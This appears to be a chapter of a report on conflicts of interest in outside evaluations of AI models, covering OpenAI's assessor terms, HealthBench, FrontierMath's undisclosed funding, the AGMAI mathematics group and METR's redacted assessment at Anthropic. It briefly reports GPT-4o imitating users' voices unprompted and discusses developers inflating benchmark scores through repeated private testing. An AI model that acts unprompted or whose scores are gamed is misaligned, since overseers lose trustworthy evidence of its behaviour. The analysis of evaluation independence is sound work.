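In November 2025, OpenAI published its terms for outside assessors, with excerpts from contracts. It offers all of them compensation, as money or as free use of its models, though some decline it. The compensation does not depend on the result. Assessors may use their work in non-commercial research, but they need OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual accuracy.

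| Arrangement | Who is named | Pay | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 testers, 2022–23 | 41 individuals | About $100 an hour for most interviewees | Some gave press interviews after the launch |
| OpenAI's outside assessors, 2025 terms | Some organisations | Offered to all | Needs OpenAI's written approval |
| Anthropic's chemistry and biology panels, 2026 | Fields of expertise only | Not given with the results | Anthropic summarises the scores |
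| METR on Claude Mythos 5.2, 2026 | The organisation | None | METR drafts, Anthropic can edit, METR approves |

In one of the excerpts, confidential information includes the terms of the agreement. Read literally, this means an expert would need permission to tell a journal what OpenAI had paid her. OpenAI might readily give permission, but it would be simpler for the contract to give experts the right to disclose their ties to the company.

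Another excerpt limits confidentiality to two years for anything that isn't a trade secret, and exempts academic findings based on publicly released versions of a model. So an expert who disagrees with OpenAI's account could repeat her test after the launch and publish the result. She couldn't do this for a fault that she could find only in a version without safeguards.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for secrecy before release. Ahmad and colleagues note that publicising a new way around a model's safeguards could help people misuse it. Testers with early access also find faults. OpenAI used more than 100 outside red teamers for GPT-4o, and people testing the model discovered that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI developed safeguards against this. Some security specialists who tested GPT-4 told Murgia that its answers became considerably safer during testing.

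The case for paying experts is even stronger. Testers can spend hours on disturbing material, and Ahmad and colleagues list fair pay as one of the protections they need. If the work were unpaid, it would be left to people with private means or generous employers, who might have ties of their own.

These arguments justify withholding dangerous details, but not letting the developer decide whether an expert may publish her overall conclusion. Adan and colleagues' standard is that independent evaluators can communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer. Requiring the developer's approval is hard to reconcile with that standard, even if OpenAI has never used the requirement to suppress criticism. METR and others have published reports after OpenAI's review, so the requirement is not a blanket ban.

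OpenAI has sometimes handled disagreement better. When it asked outsiders to review its methods for estimating the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, it published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Readers can judge those reasons, which they can't do if the company keeps an expert's objection private.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

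OpenAI's largest published project with physicians is HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 realistic health conversations. The company built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). *TheraAgent* (2026) reports that the work took a year and that the physicians covered 26 specialties and 49 languages.

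Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the reply. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies, about ten per conversation. TechRound reported that a criterion can be worth up to ten points, or carry a penalty for bad advice. OpenAI's own model GPT-4.1 then marks which criteria the reply meets. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

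Suppose a user describes chest pain. A physician might award 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for plain language, and deduct 8 for suggesting a home remedy first. The maximum is 20. A reply that recommends an ambulance in plain language, but only after a home remedy, earns 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 points, or 30%. If the physician had set the penalty at 4 points, the same reply would have scored 50%. The people who set the weights can therefore change the result as much as the graders can.

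OpenAI also compared its models with physicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, but that by April 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians. OpenAI designed the test and supplied both the models and the grader. When it released gpt-oss, OpenAI published a HealthBench chart containing only its own models, which helped readers choose among its products but not compare them with a rival's. The larger gpt-oss model scored 57.6%, close to o3's 59.8% and far above GPT-4o's 32.0%.

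A successor, *HealthBench Professional*, tests models on tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, such as writing notes and researching treatments. At least three physicians worked on the criteria for each example. OpenAI released the benchmark alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product for the same users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 had outperformed physicians with unlimited time and web access. The timing gave OpenAI a commercial interest in a good score. But OpenAI chose examples partly because they were difficult for its own models, which should lower its scores relative to those of rivals with different weaknesses.

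### What outsiders found when they checked

OpenAI released HealthBench's conversations and criteria, along with many of the physicians' grades. Shah, who works on MedHELM, another project for testing medical AI, told Fierce Healthcare (*OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*) that HealthBench was "a great first step" and that his team looked forward to using it.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 grades that 186 of the physicians gave on 34 widely used criteria. Usually two physicians judged whether the same reply met the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. This is worse than it sounds, because the physicians marked 77% of judgements as "met", and two people who ticked "met" at random at that rate would disagree in only about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23).

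Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies but disagreed about borderline ones. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording. Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect on disagreement. The people who write the conversations could therefore reduce some of the disagreement by including the missing facts.

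OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grades with the physicians' using macro-F1, a score that weights "met" and "not met" equally and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Two other teams have since used the same data.

| Grader compared with physicians | Macro-F1 | Who calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.709 | OpenAI |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.707 | *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) |
| Gemma-4-31B, a Google model | 0.698 | *MeditronFO* (2026) |
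| Other physicians | 0.672 | *MeditronFO* |

GPT-4.1 agrees with the physicians about as well as they agree with one another, but that doesn't settle whether it favours OpenAI's models. *MeditronFO* regraded the larger gpt-oss model with a different grader. The score fell by 6.4 points on the subset of criteria that several physicians had validated, but it rose on the full benchmark and on the hardest questions. If GPT-4.1 simply favoured its maker's models, switching graders should have lowered all three scores. These changes also mean that HealthBench scores from different graders shouldn't be compared.

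A more serious weakness, unrelated to conflicts of interest, is that physicians can write penalties only for mistakes they anticipate, so a reply can contain an invented fact and lose no points. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted errors into o3's answers and asked three graders to score the original and altered versions. Each grader most often gave both versions the same score, and all three reached the same verdict on only 37.7% of the pairs.

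*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) bases its reference answers on Cochrane systematic reviews so that they depend less on one physician's opinion. Physicians have not yet reviewed its draft criteria. The plan is for physicians to grade 52 answers without knowing which system wrote them, with the method of analysis fixed in advance.

### Do paid experts grade leniently?

Researchers don't seem to have run an experiment on AI graders like Murrie's with forensic experts. Such an experiment would randomly tell some graders that the developer had hired them and others that a regulator had. Without one, the available evidence is indirect.

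Borgohain and Mariathas found that consistent differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Removing the votes of seven outliers changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. These results suggest that individual physicians' leniency had little effect, but OpenAI had recruited all of them. If they all passed slightly more answers than an unconnected physician would, the 2.4% would stay the same.

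A second group of graders could reveal a bias shared by the first. To measure reliability, *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, had 90 physicians and a separate, more senior group of 45 grade the same answers. OpenAI could do the same with a group recruited by a medical college, and hide which company's model wrote each answer.

Some GPT-4 testers publicly criticised OpenAI's work even though the company had paid them. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, told Murgia that even later versions of the model showed overt stereotypes about marginalised groups, and that it invented more facts in Farsi than in English. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, called for "much more robust safety evaluations". Many of the testers also thought OpenAI had been rigorous. But people who agree to talk to a journalist may be unusually outspoken, and their willingness to criticise a company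 in an interview doesn't show that they would give its model a bad grade.

It can also be unclear whether an expert who favors the developer would grade high or low. Developers benefit from high grades on HealthBench but from low grades in a test of weapons knowledge, where they suggest that the model is safe to release. Anthropic's chemists and biologists rated Claude Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Two of the three chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which is level 3, and the third gave it 0.

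The biologists who had tested both Mythos 5.1 and its predecessor rated the newer model the same or lower, although Anthropic considered it generally more capable. The biologists may have been lenient, but a generally more capable model isn't necessarily better at every specialised task, and there are too few ratings to tell which explanation is right.

### What the developer chooses

There is better evidence that the developer's own choices matter, including its choice of experts. If Anthropic had averaged the three chemists' scores, the result would have been 2, compared with 3 without the third chemist. Inviting one expert can therefore move the average by a whole level, even if everyone grades honestly.

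*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (CB stands for chemical and biological) criticises Anthropic for relying heavily on what may have been fewer than ten experts. The reviewers agreed with the company that the model probably couldn't replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. But they noted that Anthropic had let outsiders assess a near-final version for other risks, such as those from autonomous behaviour, and had disclosed no equivalent check for chemical and biological risks. They wanted an outside assessor to see the unpublished evidence and publish a conclusion, as SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports.

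The developer also chooses how many resources the model gets in a test. The same reviewers examined an automated test in which the model and human participants designed RNA sequences. They estimated that the humans had received two to ten times the resources the model had, measured by cost, and worried that the model could have done better with more computing. Having biologists grade the results could not correct for this difference in resources.

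OpenAI makes similar choices before its red teamers start. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI staff generally make the first list of areas to test, though outside experts can broaden it. They add that testers' findings can depend on which version of the model they receive. Early versions may have faults that OpenAI later fixes, while safeguards in late versions may hide the model's abilities.

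The developer then decides what to publish. In medicine, Oostrom traced most of the advantage of sponsored drugs in psychiatric trials to this step. Nobody has measured its effect in AI testing, because outsiders don't know which results companies withhold. Companies correct some errors publicly. Nineteen days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench scores because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly.

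Publishing a test lets other people reuse it and change how it is scored. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench's criteria to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, then recalculated the scores without the criteria that reward telling people to seek medical care. Outsiders can't do this with a confidential weapons test, so for those tests it matters more who chooses the experts and who may see the full results.

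Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that AI companies can't credibly evaluate their own products, just as drug companies can't approve their own drugs. They propose that independent panels of experts with differing views set the standards. Mostly different experts would then apply those standards to sample answers, and the graded answers would be used to calibrate automated graders. Several of the paper's authors work for Forum AI, which builds evaluations of this kind, so they also have an interest in the argument. They keep their test questions secret so that developers can't train models to pass, but the public must then trust Forum AI's choice of questions instead of OpenAI's.

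## Mathematicians, the FrontierMath benchmark and the 2026 advisory group

Graders have less room for judgement in mathematics than in medicine or biology, because most test answers are either right or wrong. A developer can still gain an unfair advantage by seeing the questions in advance. OpenAI had that opportunity with FrontierMath, a benchmark that many mathematicians helped to write without knowing who was paying for it.

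### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute, paid more than 60 mathematicians to write original, unpublished problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, and the hardest take days. The answer is often a whole number or a formula, so a program can mark it. This makes secrecy essential, because a model that has seen the answer can repeat it without solving the problem.

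Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 in a paper that didn't mention OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI unveiled its o3 model with a score of 25.2%. No earlier model had scored above 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI in a footnote for its "support in creating the benchmark". The footnote didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

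In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch wrote on LessWrong, a discussion forum, that the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role, even after the o3 announcement. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch would use them. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. *'Manipulative and disgraceful'* (Meyer, 2025) reports that he said the contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier, and that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. The AI critic Gary Marcus, whom the article's title quotes, wanted OpenAI to reveal whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development.

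Epoch then published the main terms in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.
- It had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. For those, it would get the problems without the solutions.
- Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
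- Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November announcement and received permission before the o3 announcement in December.
- Epoch was free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

The contract explains why Epoch didn't name OpenAI in November, but not why many of the mathematicians never heard that any AI company was involved. Epoch accepted that it should have told them.

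### What disclosure could and couldn't repair

Epoch failed its contributors because they couldn't consider the sponsor when deciding whether to write problems. This mattered to people with views about AI risk. *some lessons from the openai frontiermath debacle*, by someone who worked on the project, describes drafting an email to withdraw from it. The writer thought the project did less for AI safety, relative to capabilities, than their other research. They never sent the email and later thought that staying had been right. Disclosure fixes this failure only if it comes while a mathematician can still decline or ask for different terms, and the January apology came after contributors had handed over their problems.

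Readers of the November paper had a different grievance. They couldn't know that OpenAI, the company most likely to advertise a high score, had paid for the test. Disclosure would have fixed this, but the December footnote mentioned only the funding, not OpenAI's access to the solutions. Readers of the footnote might have wondered whether Epoch marked OpenAI's answers leniently, which is hard to do when a program marks them. The more serious concern was what OpenAI could have done with the solutions, and readers couldn't ask about that without knowing it had them.

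After OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems became public in January, its rivals were still at a disadvantage because OpenAI could see problems that Google and Anthropic could not.

A developer can gain that advantage without breaking the promise about training. *some lessons* considers it unlikely that OpenAI trained on the problems, but warns that a developer with a good private test can run it at any time to find out which changes improve a model. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a model, each of which would solve 25% of such problems in the long run, and tests them all on the same 237 problems. If their errors are independent, luck alone will raise the best score to about 30%. If the developer releases that version and advertises its score, it overstates the model's ability by about five points.

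A held-out set of test problems, which the evaluator keeps from the developer, can reveal this. The lucky version would score about 30% on the problems the developer used and about 25% on the held-out ones. The promise not to train is much weaker protection, because an outsider can't easily check whether a company has kept it.

### Epoch's own test of o3

Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said in January 2025 that he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it without its own test. The economist Paul Romer was sure that OpenAI would never allow such a test. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argued that a technology company can gain from misleading people even briefly if this helps it dominate a market.

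Epoch tested o3 after its public release and published the result on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The model scored about 10% (BusinessGhana, *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*), compared with the 25% that OpenAI had announced.

The gap is not clear evidence that OpenAI exaggerated, because the two tests differed in several ways. Epoch AI says OpenAI might have given the model better supporting software, let it use more computing time, or benefited from a different selection of problems, since OpenAI used 180 and Epoch used 290.

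The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If Epoch's larger set included those 180, the same 45 answers would have produced a score of at least 16%.

The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was a different model and that every released setting used less computing power than the version it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December figure may therefore have been accurate for a system that the public couldn't use. Because the model, software and problems all differed, the comparison couldn't show whether OpenAI's access to the solutions had helped.

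### Can the held-out problems detect an advantage?

Romer also objected to the held-out set because OpenAI would receive the 50 problems without their solutions but could pay other mathematicians to solve them. Romer compared this to a rich student seeing the exam early and hiring help to prepare the answers.

The objection is sound, and it still applies to most of the held-out problems. By 2026, FrontierMath had three tiers of increasing difficulty and a fourth tier of research-level problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes what OpenAI could see at that point and how one of its models performed.

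| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the private set | 290 | 48 |
| Problems OpenAI had with solutions | 237 | 28 |
| Problems OpenAI had without solutions | 53 | 0 |
| Problems OpenAI didn't have | 0 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score where OpenAI had the solutions | 52% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score on the held-out problems | 42% | 55% |

Tier 4 addresses Romer's objection because OpenAI can't hire mathematicians to solve problems it hasn't seen. OpenAI could have prepared answers to the 53 held-out problems in the lower tiers, though nothing suggests that it did.

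Epoch found that neither gap between the scores was statistically significant, which is reassuring but isn't strong evidence that access made no difference. In Tiers 1–3, the model scored ten points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. With only 53 held-out problems, a rough 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −5 to 25 points, so the comparison could easily miss a real advantage of five points, like that of the lucky model version.

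The Tier 4 scores suggest the opposite. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, also did better on the Tier 4 problems OpenAI hadn't seen, solving 10 of those 20 and only 5 of the other 28. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* calls this no evidence of overfitting, meaning no sign that the model was tuned to the problems OpenAI had. That is correct, but the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide a small advantage from access. The comparison works best if the evaluator assigns problems to the two sets at random and holds out enough of them.

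### How Epoch handles sponsors in 2026

Epoch promised to disclose industry funding and data access to the public, and to future contributors before they agreed to take part. It now states on its benchmark pages that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a conflict of interest statement.

Epoch AI has also taken money from another developer, xAI, which paid for the July 2025 evaluation of its model Grok 4 and provided computing credits. Epoch says it signed no non-disclosure agreement and publishes all results regardless of performance. It published Grok 4's score of 2% on Tier 4 and noted that 8 of the 48 attempts had failed for technical reasons. The payment didn't get xAI a good score, but one unflattering result can't show that the payment had no influence.

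A program marks the answers, but Epoch still has to decide when a problem is faulty. In January 2026, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, it found mistakes affecting two Tier 4 problems, and the corrections raised only the scores of OpenAI's models. A sponsored evaluator could favour its sponsor by checking the wrong answers of the sponsor's models more carefully than those of other models. Epoch's public log records a fairer procedure, in which it regraded the answers from earlier runs for one problem and, for the other, retested every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4.

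A much larger correction followed in May 2026, when Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The older scores are now only of historical interest. The errors had no obvious connection to OpenAI's money, but secrecy helps explain why they lasted so long, because outside mathematicians could check only the dozen or so problems that Epoch had made public.

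Epoch changed the arrangement for FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched in July 2026. The benchmark contains questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, so there are no solutions yet for a sponsor to obtain. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch alone owns the benchmark and will sell anyone access to the programs that check proposed answers. OpenAI was the only buyer at the launch. It can use the programs to check its attempts, but a successful attempt is a real discovery, however many failures came before it. Epoch still has a reason to keep its only customer happy, though that reason would disappear if more developers, or none, bought access.

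### An advisory group that OpenAI doesn't pay

In September 2026, OpenAI again sought help from mathematicians, who this time set most of the terms. AI had just solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that a week later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours, signed a statement about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed it by 22 September.

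OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that a model the company began training on 28 August had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. With a backlog of results to release, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, the mathematicians instead created an independent group, AGMAI, and invited others to join. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names nine members, including Martin Hairer, Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten.

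The day after the announcement, Hairer (2026) responded in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* to speculation that the group was working for OpenAI. Hairer wrote that the members receive no money and that nobody else takes part in their discussions. The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, provides their technical, legal and communications support. They have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public or whom they can consult, "besides the obvious confidentiality requirements". They have much more freedom than OpenAI's outside assessors, who need the company's written approval to publish.

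Working unpaid is more practical for the group's members than it would be for people doing months of testing. The members hold senior posts at universities and research institutes, and writing recommendations takes less time than writing a benchmark. OpenAI still has some influence over the group. It chose the first people to approach, brought the group its first task, and decides what members can learn about unreleased results.

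The group's statement on independence covers only payment "for this work", but a member could have a research grant or consultancy from an AI company for other work. AGMAI's website lists the members' institutions but doesn't list any other ties or state that there are none. The ICMJE's disclosure form covers three years of such ties, and the nine members could complete it in an afternoon.

### The recommendations and OpenAI's response

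AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* on 29 September 2026, after asking mathematicians for their views and receiving over 600 replies. The group first asks AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists can't use. It then gives advice for companies that continue anyway, which it says a clear plurality of respondents supported. The group wanted to preserve human understanding of new results, because an AI can now produce a proof that the person who requested it can't follow or check.

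A group that depended on OpenAI for money might have found it harder to open with a request to stop. OpenAI published hundreds of results anyway on 6 October, most of which came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company had consulted the group and drawn on its recommendations. OpenAI included procedures for revising and citing the papers, and put the papers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It said it was still exploring community-run alternatives that would meet the group's guidelines.

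The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which wants mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, objected the next day. It accused the company of claiming legitimacy from the advisory group while ignoring the group's central premise, and called the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" (AHM, 2026).

AHM is right that OpenAI rejected the group's main request. But the group had written the rest of its advice for that situation, and a company that follows some of it has presumably done better than one that follows none. Still, a reader who sees the group's name in OpenAI's announcement may take it as an endorsement. Hairer had expected AI companies to present the group's statements however suited them, using publicity departments that nine mathematicians could not match. The members' best protection is that they can publicly disagree.

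Other critics questioned the group's purpose more than its independence. The mathematician Jerome Buzzi commented under Hairer's post that AI companies could easily have hired academics to teach them scholarly standards if they had cared about those standards, and that mathematicians would do better to organise themselves. Hairer argued in favour of joining, saying that mathematicians can hardly complain about badly presented results if they refuse to explain how to present them well. He also thought a refusal would let OpenAI portray them as out of touch. He acknowledged that nine people couldn't represent the whole profession and that companies were free to ignore them.

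### What a proof checker leaves to judgement

OpenAI accompanied its October results with proofs written for Lean, a computer program that checks mathematical arguments. This is a useful safeguard against conflicts of interest because it takes one question away from human reviewers. It works in three steps:

1. A person or an AI writes the theorem in Lean's language, which has an exact meaning for every symbol.
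2. The proof goes into the same language, broken down into small steps.
3. Lean checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results, and accepts the proof only if all of them do.

A reviewer who owns shares in OpenAI or dislikes the company can't change whether Lean accepts a proof, and anyone who doubts the result can run the check again. But in the biologist's evaluation, two competent people could defend different grades for the same seven answers.

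Someone must still confirm that the formal theorem matches its title. Suppose a careless author claims to have proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the Lean version covers only numbers that are both even and odd. Lean will accept a proof because no such numbers exist, so there can be no exceptions. A mathematician would easily notice this mistake, but could miss a subtler one in a long chain of definitions. Checking the theorem's meaning takes much less work than reading the whole proof, and others can repeat the check if the author publishes the Lean files.

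Experts may also disagree about what a correct answer shows. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper. Whether the solution showed mathematical ability or good searching is a matter of opinion, and an expert with a tie to OpenAI could lean towards the more flattering view.

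Open Problems assesses correctness and importance separately. A program checks the answer, while an editorial board of three mathematicians rates each problem's importance, from "moderately interesting" to a "breakthrough" that most mathematicians would want to hear about. The board rates each problem before any AI has solved it, so, as with a clinical trial's protocol, the members can't adjust the rating to suit whoever succeeds. When they hesitated between two ratings, they usually chose the lower one.

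Relying on checkable answers also affects what a benchmark can measure. Epoch AI acknowledges that Open Problems favours questions whose answer is a specific object or algorithm, especially in combinatorics and number theory, and that AI may be unusually good at these. People therefore still have to judge what to test, even when a program marks every answer.

Risk is harder to settle in advance. In November 2026, Anthropic published results about lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. The results included a new attack, and Lean had checked the proofs. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack didn't break the two main US standards. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to encryption that resists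 quantum computers.

A panel member with a tie to Anthropic couldn't have changed the theorem, but could have influenced the forecast or the advice. The direction of that influence isn't obvious, since a company may want its discovery to look important and also want to avoid blame for causing alarm. Who appoints and pays such a panel, and what ties its members have, therefore matters far more for its view of the danger than for the mathematics. The US standards agency, NIST, made its own assessment and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. NIST has a reason to defend standards it chose itself, but its interest differs from Anthropic's, so its agreement gives the panel's view some support.

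## METR at Anthropic and other evaluators inside AI companies

A company holds the figures on how quickly its unreleased models are improving, and outsiders need its permission to see them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave that permission to some outside evaluators. An evaluator working inside the company can learn far more than one who tests a finished model from outside, but the company decides how long the evaluator stays, what they look at and how much they can publish.

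### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Two weeks later, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

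Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, the units AI companies use to measure how much their models are used. METR used most of them to analyse data. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing for its share sale. Anthropic did not immediately comment on the findings.

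METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as a right answer. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The last column of the table multiplies each growth figure by 12 to show how many months of progress at the old rate now fit into a year.

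| Calculation | Growth compared with the earlier rate | Months of earlier progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main calculation | 1.9 times | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval for it | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 17 |

METR said its uncertainty was high and that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it. It also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. If growth has doubled and the causes add together, growth without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

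Whether the answer is above or below 2 matters a lot because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, provided AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and hadn't seen the unredacted report, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR was in much the same position as the hypothetical biologist with seven arguable answers, because competent people could put this result above or below the threshold. METR helped readers by publishing the calculations that came out lower.

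It isn't obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred. Investors may pay more for a company whose models are improving quickly, but a speed-up also brought Anthropic closer to a warning threshold it had set itself, in the same weeks that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking the whole industry to slow down. METR describes its mission as finding evidence about the risks of AI so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes, and people who join for that reason may be more inclined than most to believe in a dangerous acceleration. Under Bero and Grundy's rules, such a conviction isn't a conflict of interest. There is also no reason to expect it to offset any influence Anthropic had.

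### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

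These terms are better than those given to OpenAI's outside assessors in 2025, who needed written approval before publishing anything. Anthropic could remove METR's reasons but not its verdict. Without the reasons, readers can't check the verdict, and METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. The National Academies committee had this situation in mind when it argued for rules about conflicts of interest. If METR had been able to publish all the data, a sceptic could have redone the calculations and ignored METR's relationship with Anthropic.

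According to METR, Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. That reason is credible, and people worried about a race between AI companies might even welcome it. But Anthropic alone decides which passages qualify, so a reader can't tell whether a passage was withheld to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment. Another expert might also have interpreted the missing evidence differently, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

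A second expert could examine the evidence in confidence, and the British House of Commons committee on business and science has asked for something similar. Its chair, Liam Byrne, requested the full report, but Anthropic declined on 4 December because the redacted material was commercially sensitive. The same day, in his letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He noted that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and has called the findings serious. He also took the company's reasoning as support for the view that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. That seems a lot to conclude from one refusal, but he is right on the narrower point that a good reason not to publish something isn't a good reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential.

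Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. METR hadn't yet reached any conclusion on this, so there was nothing to redact. Anthropic may have had an ordinary reason, such as a shortage of time, but a company that can cancel a check has more control over an assessment than one that can only redact the findings. Readers know about the dropped check only because METR mentioned it.

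### A job offer during the assessment

One member of METR's team had discussed a role with Anthropic and declined its offer. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague with no such conflict to review the evaluator's work. Nothing suggests that the talks affected the findings.

For as long as the talks lasted, though, this was a fairly serious conflict by the National Academies' criteria. A job at a leading AI company can be worth far more than the few thousand dollars that OpenAI paid each GPT-4 tester. The team was small, so each member's judgement mattered a good deal, and most readers would never see the evidence. Even if Anthropic intended no influence, an evaluator who hoped to work there would have had a reason to be agreeable.

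A colleague's review works well for calculations and wording, because the reviewer can redo the sums and compare the draft with the data. It can't do much to detect a lack of effort. If an evaluator doesn't ask an awkward follow-up question in an interview, nothing in the transcript will show that it was left out. Recusal would have avoided this problem, but a replacement would have had to learn the company's data from scratch in the middle of an eleven-week project.

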